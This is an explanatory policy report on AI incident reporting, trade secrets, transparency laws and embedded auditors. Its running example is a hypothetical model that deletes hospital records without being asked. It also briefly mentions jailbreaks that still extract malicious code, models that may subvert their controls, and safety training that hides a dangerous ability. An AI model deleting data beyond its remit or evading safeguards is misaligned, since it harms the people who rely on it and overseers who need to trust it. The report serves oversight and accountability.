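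Tesla has used this narrow exception to keep most crash narratives from the public. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* found that Tesla files roughly 85 percent of all driver-assistance reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, and withholds the narrative in 99.9 percent of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. The Washington Post sued for Tesla's records, and in 2026 a federal judge largely sided with Tesla. According to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), the judge found that publishing the narratives and version data would cause competitive harm, but that NHTSA had not shown the same for the field on driving conditions.

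Tesla had also withheld the narratives of all 17 of its robotaxi crashes, but it later published them. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reproduces the details. In seven cases, somebody else hit a Tesla that was stopped or barely moving, and in two, a remote human operator had taken over and driven into a fence or a barricade. In six others, the car touched something, such as a pole, a chain or a parked truck. Critics had seen only the number of crashes for nearly a year, so withholding the narratives probably made Tesla look worse than publishing them would have.

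Electrek's reporters have also matched reports with withheld narratives to real crashes, using the city, month, time and speed that remain public. By mid-October they had identified nine fatal crashes that the news had covered without mentioning driver assistance. Tesla reported that the system was on in all nine, but not that it caused any of them. If reporters can identify individual crashes among thousands, they will soon be able to identify which of a handful of AI developers filed an anonymous report.

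### Why crash counts are not crash rates

NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Without the distance, nobody can calculate the figure that most readers want:

crash rate = crashes ÷ miles driven with the system on

Suppose one manufacturer reports 400 crashes over 2 billion miles and another reports 20 crashes over 20 million. The first has twenty times as many crashes but only 0.2 per million miles, against 1 per million for the second. If the second manufacturer hears about only half of its crashes, its true rate is 2 per million. Motorway miles also differ from city miles, so even a correct rate can mislead.

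*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats the crash reports as useful for monitoring but not enough on their own to compare the safety of different systems. In October 2024, for example, the reports prompted NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software failed to notice poor visibility and warn the driver. The investigation covers about 2.4 million cars, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Reports of individual crashes can justify such a large investigation because so many cars share the software. Reports of individual incidents can justify a similarly broad investigation when many products are built on one AI model.

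AI developers could supply the missing usage figures, which are needed to turn incident counts into rates, more easily than carmakers. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can count how often customers use it and how often the model could change their files. Suppose Tarn reported three mass deletions in 600,000 sessions with access to a database, and a rival reported one in 20,000. Tarn reported more deletions, but its rate of one in 200,000 sessions is a tenth of the rival's.

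Adding session counts to AI incident reports would take little effort and be valuable, with some limits. Developers of open models can't count what other people do with their copies. Sessions also vary more than miles, from a two-line question to a ten-hour coding job. And AI incidents can be harder to identify than car crashes, which leave a wreck for the police to find. A model's wrong answer about a drug dose may be recorded as a nurse's mistake.

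### Medical devices: the reports that nobody could read

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public database of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, known as MAUDE. From 1999, a programme called alternative summary reporting let some manufacturers bypass the database for problems that the FDA considered "well-known and well-established", MD+DI (2019) reported. They sent the agency private quarterly spreadsheets instead, according to Medical Device Network. The FDA wanted to reduce paperwork, which was reasonable because officials learn little from repeated reports of the same problem.

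In March 2019, KFF Health News (then Kaiser Health News) revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the hidden system since 2016. *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database* reports that the FDA had received 84 public reports of harm related to surgical staplers, but nearly 10,000 through the hidden route. A stapler that fails to seal tissue can cause serious bleeding or infection, yet a surgeon who looked up staplers in MAUDE would have concluded that they rarely failed.

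Surgeons knew otherwise from experience, but each saw only a few cases. After Douglas Kwazneski watched a stapler malfunction, he surveyed leading surgeons and found that more than two-thirds had seen the same thing or knew a colleague who had. He did not know that the FDA had granted the makers an exemption.

On 21 June 2019, the FDA released more than six million of the hidden reports, which dated back to 1999, according to ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*. Nearly half a million concerned breast implants. Orthopedics This Week's *FDA Digs Up Hidden Adverse Event Data* reports that 13 manufacturers lost their exemptions. The FDA had been winding the programme down since 2017, so journalists weren't solely responsible for ending it. Between the March investigation and the June release, an advisory panel also recommended a higher risk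 class for staplers, with more safety requirements. These changes don't establish that fewer patients were hurt. The report counts couldn't establish that either, because they don't include the number of operations.

The FDA's replacement programme still lets manufacturers report malfunctions in quarterly summaries, but those summaries go into MAUDE, a database anyone can read.

This lesson applies to AI better than the other two. The FDA's experience suggests that any quarterly count of AI near misses should be public, and publishing a total gives attackers very little useful information. The count should include familiar faults, such as language models inventing facts, although developers will argue that these aren't worth reporting. A familiar fault in a model used ten million times a day can do a great deal of damage, and only the total would show whether it was getting worse.

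Regulators should also publish any exemptions and name the companies that hold them. Surgeons could have pressed for better staplers, or watched more closely for misfires, if they had known which makers no longer had to report publicly. Similarly, firms that build products on Heron can limit its access to a database only if they know that it sometimes deletes things.

In both industries, the cause of an incident can be hard to establish. A misfire may be the fault of the stapler or the surgeon holding it, and a deletion may be caused by Heron, the firm that connected it to the database or a badly worded instruction. A category such as "deleted records without being asked" lets a developer count the event before anyone has determined the cause.

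## What may developers keep secret?

The number of deleted records reveals little, but the reports it comes from can contain a company's methods, a way to break into its model, instructions for something dangerous and patients' names. Companies and lawmakers tend to call all of these "confidential", but each needs to be protected from different people and for a different length of time.

### Four reasons for secrecy

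| Reason | Example | Who should not see it | How long the reason lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | Registry entry: the number and kinds of layers in Heron's network | Rival developers | Until rivals match or overtake the design |
| Security of the model | Red-team report: split requests that still get malicious code out of Heron | Attackers, and therefore the public | Until Tarn fixes the flaw |
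| Hazardous knowledge | Red-team report: a model's correct answers about making a pathogen | Almost everyone, including most officials | Indefinitely |
| Personal data | Incident report: names and diagnoses of patients who missed treatment | The public, and anyone at Tarn or the regulator who doesn't need them | At least the patient's lifetime |

Only another developer could profit from knowing Heron's layer counts. Commercial value is therefore a reason not to publish the design, but a weak reason to withhold it from regulators, who don't sell models.

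Competitors may be among the first who should hear about a security flaw. A method of getting around one model's safeguards often works on others, so a developer that hides it from competitors leaves those companies' customers exposed. Developers should keep the method from the public, because nobody can identify in advance the people who would use it.

Unlike a security flaw, hazardous knowledge stays dangerous after the developer has fixed the model. Once Tarn retrains Heron, an old attack prompt may no longer work, but a correct answer about a pathogen is still correct. Regulators need to know that the model gave expert-level help and that a qualified biologist checked this, but they seldom need to read the answer itself.

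Tarn can disclose its own commercial secrets, but it can't waive the privacy of the hospital's patients. It shouldn't receive their names just because it has to file a report. The number of patients, the treatment they missed and how ill they became would normally be enough for the report.

None of the four reasons for secrecy covers information that is merely embarrassing. Tarn never tested Heron on a live database. Admitting this might drive away customers and help the patients' lawyers, but no rival could use it to build a better model. A company in that position will be tempted to call the missing test a trade secret. That would be harder if it had to say who could misuse the information and how.

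### Redacting a published document

California and New York let a frontier developer redact the documents it must publish when redaction is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The wording in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) is almost identical to California's. Neither list mentions personal data, but developers could usually redact it to comply with privacy laws.

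Suppose Tarn has become a large frontier developer and wants to remove two paragraphs from its transparency report. It must describe "the character and justification" of the redaction. A good note would explain that the paragraphs contain prompts that still defeat Heron's safeguards, and that Tarn will publish them after a fix. Readers would learn almost nothing from a note that reads "trade secret." The statutes allow less explanation where the explanation would reveal the secret, and they don't set a minimum.

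Both states ask large developers only for summaries of their risk assessments, so Tarn could leave the awkward material out of the summary, which would be easier than redacting it. On a literal reading, Tarn would then have no redactions to justify, and the redaction rule wouldn't oblige it to keep an original. New York closes part of this gap by requiring safety frameworks to describe the company's practices "in detail", words that California's statute doesn't include.

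Neither state requires a developer to submit the unredacted text to anyone or to have an official review its redactions in advance. California's attorney general could sue over a document so heavily redacted that it no longer complies with the law. But the penalties in AGORA's text of the statute apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that redacts half its transparency report risks no fine under this law.

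### Reports that the public cannot request

Incident reports and the summaries of risk from internal use get much stronger protection. Both states exempt them entirely from public-records law, so a developer doesn't have to claim that anything in them is secret. California also exempts whistleblower reports.

California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify limits on public access to official records. In AGORA's text of the statute, they say that releasing these reports could endanger the public or hinder the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a report while an attack is under way, but a poor one for withholding all of it indefinitely after the developer has fixed the fault. The exemption also protects trade secrets, which the lawmakers don't mention in their justification.

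New York seems to have made a mistake when copying California's exemption. The exemption in New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) covers assessments of internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to file the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's office may also add reporting or publication requirements, including for information that emerges after a critical safety incident. This power could matter more, since the office could use it to make developers publish a short account of each incident while the original report stays confidential.

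### Europe's duty of confidentiality

Developers in the EU give more information to officials and publish less than developers in California, who release their transparency reports directly to the public (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*, 2025).

Since 2 August 2025, Article 78 of the AI Act has required the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. They must protect trade secrets, source code, public and national security, and the integrity of inspections and legal proceedings. They may request only data strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers, must secure it against intrusion, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Article 55 applies the same duty to information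 that providers of models with systemic risk submit, including Tarn's test results and incident reports.

The confidentiality duty does not stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings. Article 78 also refers to the exceptions in the EU's trade-secrets directive, which protect journalists' freedom of expression and people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

Members of the public can ask the Commission for documents under a separate EU regulation from 2001. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Because the AI Office is part of the Commission, a journalist could use this regulation to request Tarn's incident report. A court might then have to decide how the public-interest test fits with Article 78. California's exemption has no public-interest test,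 so the journalist could not rely on one there.

### Confidential by habit: US federal records

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from US federal agencies. Its fourth exemption covers trade secrets and commercial or financial information that is "confidential", and for 45 years most federal courts read that word narrowly. Agencies could normally withhold information they had required a company to provide only if they showed that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to obtain in future.

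The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the country took in food stamps, and a grocers' trade group fought the request. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is required.

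Suppose a federal agency collected Heron's failure rates. To withhold them under the old test, the agency would have had to explain how rivals could use them. Under the new test, it could rely largely on the fact that Tarn never publishes them. An industry that discloses little can thus gain a legal basis for continuing to do so, even though the law is meant to promote open government.

Congress had already limited the damage in a 2016 amendment, which lets an agency withhold a record under this exemption only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that the protected interests are the company's commercial or financial ones, which brings back a form of the harm test. That may be why competitive harm still mattered in the dispute over Tesla's crash narratives. The public benefit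 of disclosure is not a factor in either rule, so a record that revealed a serious danger would get no extra weight.

### When publication takes property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property protected by this clause.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on the safety of its pesticides, and objected when Congress allowed the agency to publish some of it. The Court divided the data by date:

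- Before October 1972, the law promised no secrecy, so Monsanto had no reasonable basis for expecting it.
- From then until September 1978, the law let companies mark trade secrets and promised to protect them. Publishing those could be a taking.
- After that, Monsanto knew the agency could publish safety data and chose to apply for registration anyway, so it had no claim.

Even for the middle period, the remedy was to ask for compensation, not to stop the agency from publishing.

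California now gives developers who file incident reports a promise much like the one Monsanto had in the middle period. If the state later published trade secrets from reports that Tarn filed in 2026, Tarn would have a decent claim for compensation. Its claim would be much weaker for reports filed after the law changed. States therefore have a reason to decide early what they will publish, and New York can still do so before its first reports arrive in January.

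A later case helps developers more. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand by weight, and allowed the state to publish the lists if this might reduce health risks. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston struck down the scheme as a taking, though the judges in the majority gave different reasons. The lead opinion distinguished Monsanto, which had received a valuable registration in exchange for its data. The tobacco companies would have received only permission to keep selling a legal product. A frontier developer could make the same complaint, since California and New York don't license models.

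The appeals court that covers California took a different view of an Oregon law on drug prices. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh and Bea, 2025), drug makers challenged having to explain large price increases to a state agency. The agency publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. The drug makers argued that any use of this exception would be a taking. According to FindLaw, the court weighed the companies' reasonable expectations, the economic impact and the character of the government's action, and found that none of these supported the drug makers. Judge Bea, who dissented on another point, agreed on this one because Oregon's trade-secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception.

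That reasoning may not apply well to AI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Pharma Group Tells Justices Oregon Law Threatens Trade Secrets* (2026), the drug makers complain that the court held their choice of a highly regulated industry against them. AI developers have been almost unregulated for most of their history, so they can more plausibly say that they expected secrecy. The drug makers have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and in June 2026 the justices invited the federal government to comment (Scherer, *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*, 2026).

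A developer that brings such a claim still has to identify a secret. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that specific "nuts and bolts" information is easier to claim as a secret than general descriptions, because competitors can copy it directly. Heron's exact mix of training data might qualify, but the statement that Tarn trained it on "text and computer code" would not.

### When disclosure is compelled speech

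The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The test a court applies often decides the case. Under strict scrutiny, the toughest test, a state must show that a rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and most rules fail. Rules about commercial speech usually face intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary.

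In 2024, California lost an important case over a law that required large social media companies to report to the attorney general how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that later decided the Oregon case, held that the state was probably compelling companies to express opinions on contested political subjects, and it applied strict scrutiny. California later agreed not to enforce those requirements.

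A year later, the Oregon ruling limited the damage to disclosure laws. The court treated facts about a drug on the market, including the reasons for its price, as commercial speech, and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. Judge Bea thought making companies explain their pricing strategy went beyond commercial speech. *What you don't know can hurt you*, from the legal newsletter partoftheappeal, concludes that in the Ninth Circuit a duty to report to government now faces strict scrutiny only if it compels a political or ideological statement.

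The first big test for AI concerns training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets, covering 12 topics such as the sources, the number of data points and whether the data includes copyrighted material. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, takes trade secrets and is too vague.

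Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026, in a ruling that PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes in detail. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had never alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. On speech, he distinguished duties to report to the government from duties to tell the public directly. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to the second kind unless the speech is commercial. He thought the summaries probably were commercial speech because they help people choose between products. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on speech, but xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

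The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the court had not ruled as of 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a decision for California would leave the constitutional questions unresolved. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The state will need a good answer, because the 12 topics are a minimum and the statute doesn't define how detailed a summary must be.

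Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could endanger the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably threaten them less. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief against xAI, expects the courts to lean towards California, but he worries that repeated requests for injunctions could switch disclosure laws on and off unpredictably.

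Some disclosures required by the frontier laws would be more open to a free-speech challenge than others. A model's release date and languages are plainly facts about a product. A summary of catastrophic risk combines facts ("testers made 400 attempts") with judgements ("the remaining risk is low") on a subject that people argue about in elections, so it most resembles the reports at issue in the case California lost in 2024. Incident reports are the safest because they go to a state office and mostly describe events. The case law on both speech and property therefore encourages states to collect information confidentially and publish less of it.

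### Does telling a regulator destroy a trade secret?

xAI calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", in words that Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes. Publication can certainly do that, because a fact that everyone knows is no longer secret. But a day after suing, xAI posted its own summary and described it as revealing no trade secrets. OpenAI has also published one, which sorts its data into broad groups such as public material and data from partners. General summaries evidently don't have to destroy anything. The real dispute is about how much more detail California can demand.

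Developers sometimes extend the argument to confidential filing, where it is much weaker. A secret given to officials who must keep it confidential doesn't become generally known, and its owner hasn't stopped protecting it. California has long relied on this for dangerous chemicals. The state's hazardous-materials law (Counsel Stack's copy) requires a business to list its chemicals for the local agency even if the business believes the list reveals a trade secret. The business flags the secret, and the agency must protect it. A separate law on refinery safety, *Labor Code section 7873* (Public.Law's copy), doesn't stop public agencies from exchanging trade secrets they need for their work.

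In Oregon, drug makers had filed 1,112 reports containing 4,865 trade-secret claims by May 2020, more than four per report. By December 2023 the total had passed 10,500, according to the makers' association. Koh and Bea's court noted that the agency had never disclosed any information claimed as a trade secret, even though the law allows disclosure in the public interest. That is strong evidence that information can stay secret after a company files it with the government. It also suggests that companies label a great deal as secret when doing so has no downside, and that an agency facing thousands of claims may find it easiest to leave them unchallenged.

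A trade secret may not stay secret once it is filed with a regulator. Waymo, which operates driverless cars, filed material with California's Department of Motor Vehicles, and somebody requested it and challenged the redactions. The department told Waymo that it would release the material unredacted unless a court stopped it. Waymo got an injunction on 22 February 2022, according to O'Hagan Meyer's *Superior Court Decision Provides Roadmap for Protecting Trade Secret Information*. The secret survived because Waymo was paying attention and could afford to litigate. The blanket exemption for AI incident reports removes that risk, but it also hides information that isn't a trade secret.

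Hackers and careless officials are harder to legislate against. If each office that held a copy had an independent 1 percent chance of losing it in a given year, a developer that filed with five offices would face about a 5 percent chance (1 − 0.99^5) of at least one loss that year. Most regulators would accept that risk for layer counts that will soon be out of date, but it is a good reason not to file the text of a model's answers about a pathogen.

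Confidential filing exposes a trade secret to some risk but doesn't destroy it, so a developer can't reasonably treat every filing as a publication. The size of the risk depends on the regulator's security and legal duties, which a developer can reasonably ask about before it files.

### What should the public see?

Industry groups want the law to require less disclosure. In a joint letter reproduced in the California Legislature's floor analysis of SB 53, CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that not requiring developers to disclose confidential information would work better than having them justify redactions. They also warned that the confidential summaries on internal use could attract criminals and foreign governments and, without very strong protection, "could unintentionally make us less safe".

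The security warning is fair, but the passage they quoted to support it, from the state's expert working group, is less apt. The working group advised care in disclosing specific vulnerabilities and recommended telling those who could fix them before telling anyone else. The bill sent summaries to a state office in confidence, which is compatible with that advice. Anthropic supported the bill and wrote that it would formalise what many frontier developers already did, so developers disagree about how much harm disclosure does.

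Press-freedom advocates object to developers deciding what to keep secret. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University usually defends speakers against the state, but in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) it sided with California. It argues that accurate information about commercial products helps people make decisions as consumers and citizens, so courts should be less strict when they review laws requiring its disclosure. One of its fellows said that AI companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know", according to the institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built*. The surgical staplers are the best evidence for this view, because surgeons kept using the device unaware of failures that the regulator knew about.

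Computer-security specialists have long faced the same conflict. An old principle in cryptography holds that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key, and many specialists distrust products whose security depends on keeping the design secret. But they also avoid publishing a new flaw before anyone can fix it. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

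That compromise works less well for AI models. A software maker can usually fix a specific flaw, but an AI developer may never fully fix the one a jailbreak exploits, so publishing at a fixed deadline could release a working attack. If publication waits for a complete fix, the developer may never have to publish. Developers can avoid much of this problem by disclosing that a flaw exists but not how to exploit it. After retraining, Heron still wrote malicious code in 2 of 400 attempts. Attackers already know that every major model has weaknesses, so they would learn little from this figure, but a hospital choosing between models could use it. Tarn should keep the two prompts that succeeded from the public for as long as they work.

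## How can outsiders check a developer's claims without publishing its secrets?

If Tarn reports 2 failures in 400 attempts but keeps the prompts secret, a hospital has only Tarn's word that the figure is right. Someone the hospital trusts could examine the evidence in confidence, or Tarn could use special hardware or cryptography to prove part of its claim. Either way, the hospital would still have to take something on trust.

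### How much does the auditor get to see?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between black-box access to a model's answers, white-box access to its inner workings, and "outside-the-box" access to related records. The table adds conversations with staff because recent arrangements include them.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can establish | What remains a matter of trust | Main cost to the developer |
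|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read the outputs | That a particular failure happens | Everything the auditor didn't try | Very little, since customers can do the same |
| White-box | Also examine the weights and internal activity, and retrain the model | Whether a dangerous ability survives beneath the safeguards | That customers get the same model | A second place from which to steal the weights |
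| Documents and data | Read test results, training records and source code | What the developer tested, knew and decided | That the files are honest and complete | Exposure of trade secrets |
| Staff | Ask people what happened and why | What the files leave out | That people feel free to talk | Employees' time, and leaks that are hard to trace |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the system, works for any design and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Black-box access would have been enough to catch Heron's worst failure, which was deleting appointments. An auditor with an ordinary account and a realistic copy of a hospital's database might have seen this happen within a few days.

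An auditor who sees only a model's answers can't tell what produced them. If Heron refuses to write malicious code, the model may have lost the ability, or a separate filter may be blocking the request. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief gets the model without the filter. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the test questions can train a model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

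An auditor with the weights could briefly retrain Heron on a few examples of malicious code. If Heron regained the ability to write such code almost at once, Tarn's own retraining had probably hidden the ability instead of removing it. The auditor could also calculate which changes to a prompt would make a bad answer more likely, while a black-box tester has to guess.

Auditors don't need a copy of a model's weights, which developers have good reason to worry about handing over. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor runs any procedure on the model through an interface that prevents copying. They say this permits every white-box technique they list except copying the weights. Developers can therefore address the risk of theft by building such an interface, which makes that risk a fairly weak reason to refuse deeper audits altogether.

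Outsiders can learn things from a developer's documents that they can't learn by testing its model. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

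The public sentence was accurate, but it would have given readers a different impression from METR's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Assessors who work inside the company

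An embedded assessor can both read documents and talk to staff, and is there long enough to learn which documents to ask for. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving six METR staff "employee-like access". They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators place in the largest banks.

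METR published an assessment of Anthropic's progress in improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

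The public can read that conclusion but not most of the reasons for it. "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had negotiated the right to disclose this, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the missing material because it might help other developers move faster. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

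The arrangement shows that an outside group saw the evidence and what the group concluded. Readers still have to trust the group's judgement, which is hard here because METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic could reduce this problem by letting a second group read the same material in confidence and state whether it agrees.

For the November assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Redactions may be narrower in future. Under the terms Anthropic announced in October, it can't veto a report and can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

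OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and on 16 November the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to the organisation's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which specialises in reading models' internal activity, will monitor and debug training.

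In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but is not allowed to publish any results about such models. That is a serious gap, because most of the activity in July's attack on Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, so at least somebody with authority over the company will know what the public version omits.

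Talking to employees is also harder at OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that, under Apollo's rules, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be told before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI would therefore know about the contact before an engineer could report that her manager had ignored a warning. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for this work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

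Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That rule is easier to defend, because employees can be mistaken and Apollo may reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule requiring the company's involvement before a conversation starts mainly makes employees less likely to speak.

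The table compares two of these arrangements with the audit of a company listed on an American stock exchange.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Financial auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff | A committee of independent directors |
| Who pays | Donors to METR; Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | The company |
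| Who may redact | Anthropic, in categories fixed in advance | OpenAI may request redactions of any non-public information | Nobody redacts the opinion; the working papers stay private |
| Who may delay publication | Anthropic can't block it | OpenAI sees the report first and may ask for time | The company has a legal deadline for filing |

Delaying publication can be reasonable. If Transluce found a working attack, OpenAI would need time to fix it, and the company's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). But a finding that the company's tests are poor isn't dangerous to publish, and delaying it would mostly spare OpenAI some embarrassment. The right to delay should therefore cover only findings that an attacker could use.

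Embedding people also creates new ways for secrets to leak, which is the main drawback for the developer. METR tries to limit this risk by sorting what it knows into six levels of confidentiality and using codenames for unreleased models.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Financial auditors have a conflict of interest built into their business. They write their opinions for investors, but the company being audited pays them and can replace a strict firm with a lenient one. The conflict is worse when the auditor also sells consulting to the company. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts, and Enron collapsed the following year.

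Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit and requires the lead audit partner to be replaced after five years. Independent directors choose the auditor, and a public board inspects audit firms. The law reduced the conflict of interest but did not remove it, because the company still pays the auditor.

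A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists arranged for some factories to get an auditor chosen at random and paid from a central fund, with spot checks on the auditors' readings. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors in the new system reported more honestly, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

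METR and Transluce avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment, but they still need a company's permission to do their work. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only powers that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts people from AI labs. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside.

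The criticism of METR's powers is hard to answer, because Anthropic could in principle end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss a government examiner. The criticism of its staffing is also strong, since two and a half people working for eleven weeks comes to about half a year of one person's work. The evidence on METR's independence is more mixed. The social ties are a concern, but METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold and announced that the company had redacted most of the key evidence, which a captured evaluator would probably have avoided.

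Donations probably won't pay for this work at every large developer, and commercial firms still have the older conflicts of interest. In September, Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as another evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and it might lose work if a report frightened those businesses. Anthropic acknowledged that independent evaluation has no settled funding system.

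Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than auditing. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may be very useful to OpenAI, but outsiders shouldn't count it as an independent check.

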